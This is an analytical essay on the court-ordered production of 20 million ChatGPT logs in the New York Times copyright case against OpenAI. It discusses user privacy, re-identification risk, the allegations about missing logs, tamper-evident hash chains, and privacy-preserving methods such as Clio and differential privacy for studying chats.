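The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that it excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. The deleted chats that OpenAI kept under Wang's order come from 2025, so they can't directly fill this gap. Comparing them with kept chats from the same months could still show whether deleted chats contain more news text.

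### What each side could find in it

The publishers are looking for ChatGPT answers that copy their articles in whole or in part. They also want to know how people use ChatGPT for news, because an accurate summary could replace a visit to a newspaper's website even if it repeats none of the article's sentences. Such summaries could be evidence of harm to the market for the articles, which counts against fair use.

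OpenAI can use the same sample in its defense. If 200 of 20 million conversations contain article text, the other 19,999,800 support its argument that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for other things. But even a low share can mean many copies, since at the same rate ten billion conversations would include 100,000 with article text. The share is more relevant to what ChatGPT is for than to how much copying took place, for which the total matters more.

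### All 20 million or only the matches

In October 2025, the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant chats, which it would find partly by n-gram matching, a search for sequences of words that a chat shares with an article. For the rest, it offered statistics from classifiers, programs that sort chats by type of use without showing anyone the text.

In its appeal to Stein that December, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had no specific connection to the case, and that the users who wrote them had no chance to object. It cited a case about wiretapped telephone calls, in which an appeals court had required a judge to limit disclosure to relevant conversations. It also accused the court of inconsistency, because the Times had so far succeeded in withholding its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, for which it claimed the protection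 that journalists have for their sources.

The Times denied that any user was at risk. Its spokesperson told Fox News (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*) that OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and that a protective order would restrict who could see them.

Wang ordered full production in November and refused to reconsider in December. She found that even chats without article text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relied on how people use ChatGPT. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were "sincere" but considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

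Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), he distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he also held that a judge doesn't have to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", a narrow test that doesn't establish whether he would have made the same order himself.

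The point about relevance seems right, because if OpenAI tells a court that nearly all use is harmless, its opponents need to be able to check that claim. A search for matching words would also miss paraphrases, and the publishers would have to trust the search.

But checking a search doesn't require every chat. Suppose the search finds 200 matches, and the publishers want to be sure that it didn't miss another 200. By the 3/n limit from the medical case, they would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen unmatched chats, or 1.5% of the sample, and find none that the search should have caught. The matches and those 300,000 chats would have been enough to settle most of the questions in dispute, and the other 98.5% could have stayed private.

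### Why removing names is not enough

OpenAI's software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers from the chats. According to the company's sworn statements, it isn't designed to remove private facts that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or a trading strategy.

A few such facts can point to one person. If a chat mentions a town of 20,000 people, a job that one person in 1,000 does, and an illness that one in 50 has, we would expect only 0.4 people in the town to match by chance, so anyone who does match is quite likely to be the author. OpenAI reminded the court that two Times reporters identified one of the 650,000 anonymised users whose search queries AOL released in 2006.

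The risk of identifying users is smaller here than it was with AOL, which published its data and grouped each user's searches under one number. Only the opposing lawyers and their consultants can see the ChatGPT sample, and according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, controls are meant to prevent them from copying or printing irrelevant data. The sample is also at most 0.2% of all chats, so it will include few conversations from any one user. But one long conversation about a divorce may be enough to identify someone, and a protective order doesn't stop those allowed to read it from recognising that person.

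Critics have also asked why OpenAI had so many chats. Under the principle of data minimisation, a company should collect only the data it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. This is a little unfair, since users like being able to reopen old chats. Still, deleting chats is the only way to ensure that no court can demand them, though a company that deletes everything early will have no records to defend itself with.

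### From the 20 million to the fight over missing logs

OpenAI complied with the order, but the dispute soon moved to chats outside the sample. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to hand over another 88 million chats. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the repetition of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are valuable to the publishers because copying may have been more common then.

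The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big-City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026), a partly AI-written summary of the Tribune's reporting, reports an allegation that OpenAI deleted millions of the logs it was required to produce and substituted others. In a letter to Wang quoted in MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, the publishers say the company made tens of billions of chats "functionally unavailable" by compressing them on 24 occasions after the Times sued.

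Compressed logs can still be recovered, and OpenAI did decompress the 20 million. But processing them and removing identifying details took about two and a half months. At that speed, ten billion logs would take roughly a century, though more computers would shorten this. If logs take years to search, they may be little more useful to an opponent with a court deadline than having no logs.

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and logs for their articles (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* reports that they want legal fees and a finding in their favour about the chat logs. OpenAI calls the allegations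 "blatantly false" and accuses the Times of secretly deleting records of its own use of OpenAI's models. Under US federal rules, a judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to keep it from the other side.

The main question is still open. In early September, the US government supported OpenAI's position on training (The New Indian Express, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026). On 2 November, the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). By then, the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works. In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation argues that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and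 reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Evidence about answers may therefore matter even if OpenAI wins on training.

### What makes a log credible to an opponent

A sceptical reader of a log has to ask whether anything is missing, because even a small gap matters when the evidence is rare. If 1% of a sample of 20 million chats were missing, that would be 200,000 chats. If one in every 1,000 of those were relevant, they would add 200 relevant chats, doubling an expected total of 200.

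The sampling rule also has to be fixed before anyone knows what the sample contains. *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the 20 million chats as a random sample, but OpenAI said in its December brief that the publishers selected them from a list of metadata it supplied. Both can be true if the publishers chose at random. It would be safer for OpenAI to deposit a complete list of chat identifiers with the court, and for the parties to select from it using a random number drawn afterwards in public. If a selected chat were missing, OpenAI would have to report that instead of replacing the chat.

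Each log entry should record the model version and any filter in use. ChatGPT ran on several models between 2022 and 2024, and an average for the whole period could combine a high rate of copying before a filter was added with a low rate afterward. Without these details, OpenAI couldn't prove that the filter worked, and the publishers couldn't show which model had copied their articles.

### A hash chain with three entries

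Protection against later edits is the easiest of these requirements to meet. In a hash chain, every entry carries a digest of the one before, a short fingerprint like the hashes that identify a model's files. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. A toy version is enough to show the principle. Suppose that each entry's text is a three-digit number, and that

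digest = last three digits of 31 × (previous digest + text)

| Entry | Event | Text | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model suggests a recipe | 412 | 000 | 772 |
| 2 | The model copies part of a news article | 305 | 772 | 387 |
| 3 | The model translates an email | 918 | 387 | 455 |

For entry 1, 31 × 412 = 12,772, which gives 772. At the end of the day, the company deposits the last digest, 455, with the court.

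If an employee later changes entry 2 from 305 to 306 to hide the copying, its digest becomes 418 and the digest of entry 3 becomes 416, which doesn't match the 455 on deposit. Removing entry 2 would give 390, which doesn't match either. Without the deposit, an employee who controls the whole log could recalculate every digest and leave a chain with no visible fault.

The chain can't reveal events that nobody logged. If the software had never recorded the copied article, the company would have deposited 390 from the beginning and every later check would succeed. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

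An auditor can look for missing entries by sending test prompts and later checking that they are in the log. If the software drops 5% of requests at random, 59 prompts have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it drops only embarrassing answers, the auditor needs prompts that produce such answers. The auditor can also compare the log with billing records, which separately count the requests the system handled.

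A hash chain can accommodate users' right to delete if it holds only digests of the chats and the text is stored elsewhere. When a user deletes a chat, the company erases the text and keeps the digest. The company should add a secret random number to each chat before calculating the digest, and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the digest. The court could then count the deleted chats without learning their contents.

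### Studying chats without reading them

For many questions, nobody needs to read individual chats. Anthropic described an early system for this, Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, such as "help with job applications".
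4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the chats. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects were known, Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although their individual conversations looked harmless.

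Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to the tasks of different occupations. OpenAI took a similar approach in a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI told the court that the study covered one million de-identified messages and that none of the researchers could read them.

These methods are better for supporting OpenAI's argument about common uses than for helping the publishers find copies of their articles. If one in 100,000 conversations contained article text, a million conversations would include about ten. A system that discards small groups to protect users would probably discard those ten conversations.

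Clio's protections also depend on models noticing private details, with no mathematical guarantee. Urania, a system that Google researchers presented in 2025, adds one in the form of differential privacy. If D and D′ are two sets of chats that differ by one user's chat, a procedure M is differentially private when, for every possible set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε means the published result would be almost equally likely with or without that chat. Urania applies this to the grouping of chats and to the keywords that describe each group.

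For a simple count, adding random noise protects users well enough. With one chat per user and an ε of 0.5, the standard noise has a standard deviation of 2.8. If the true number of chats with article text is 200, the published figure will usually be within six of it, while its sampling error is about 14. OpenAI could therefore have protected users strongly and still published, with almost no loss of accuracy, how often its classifier found copied articles. The publishers would still have had to trust the classifier or have a neutral expert test it on the original chats.
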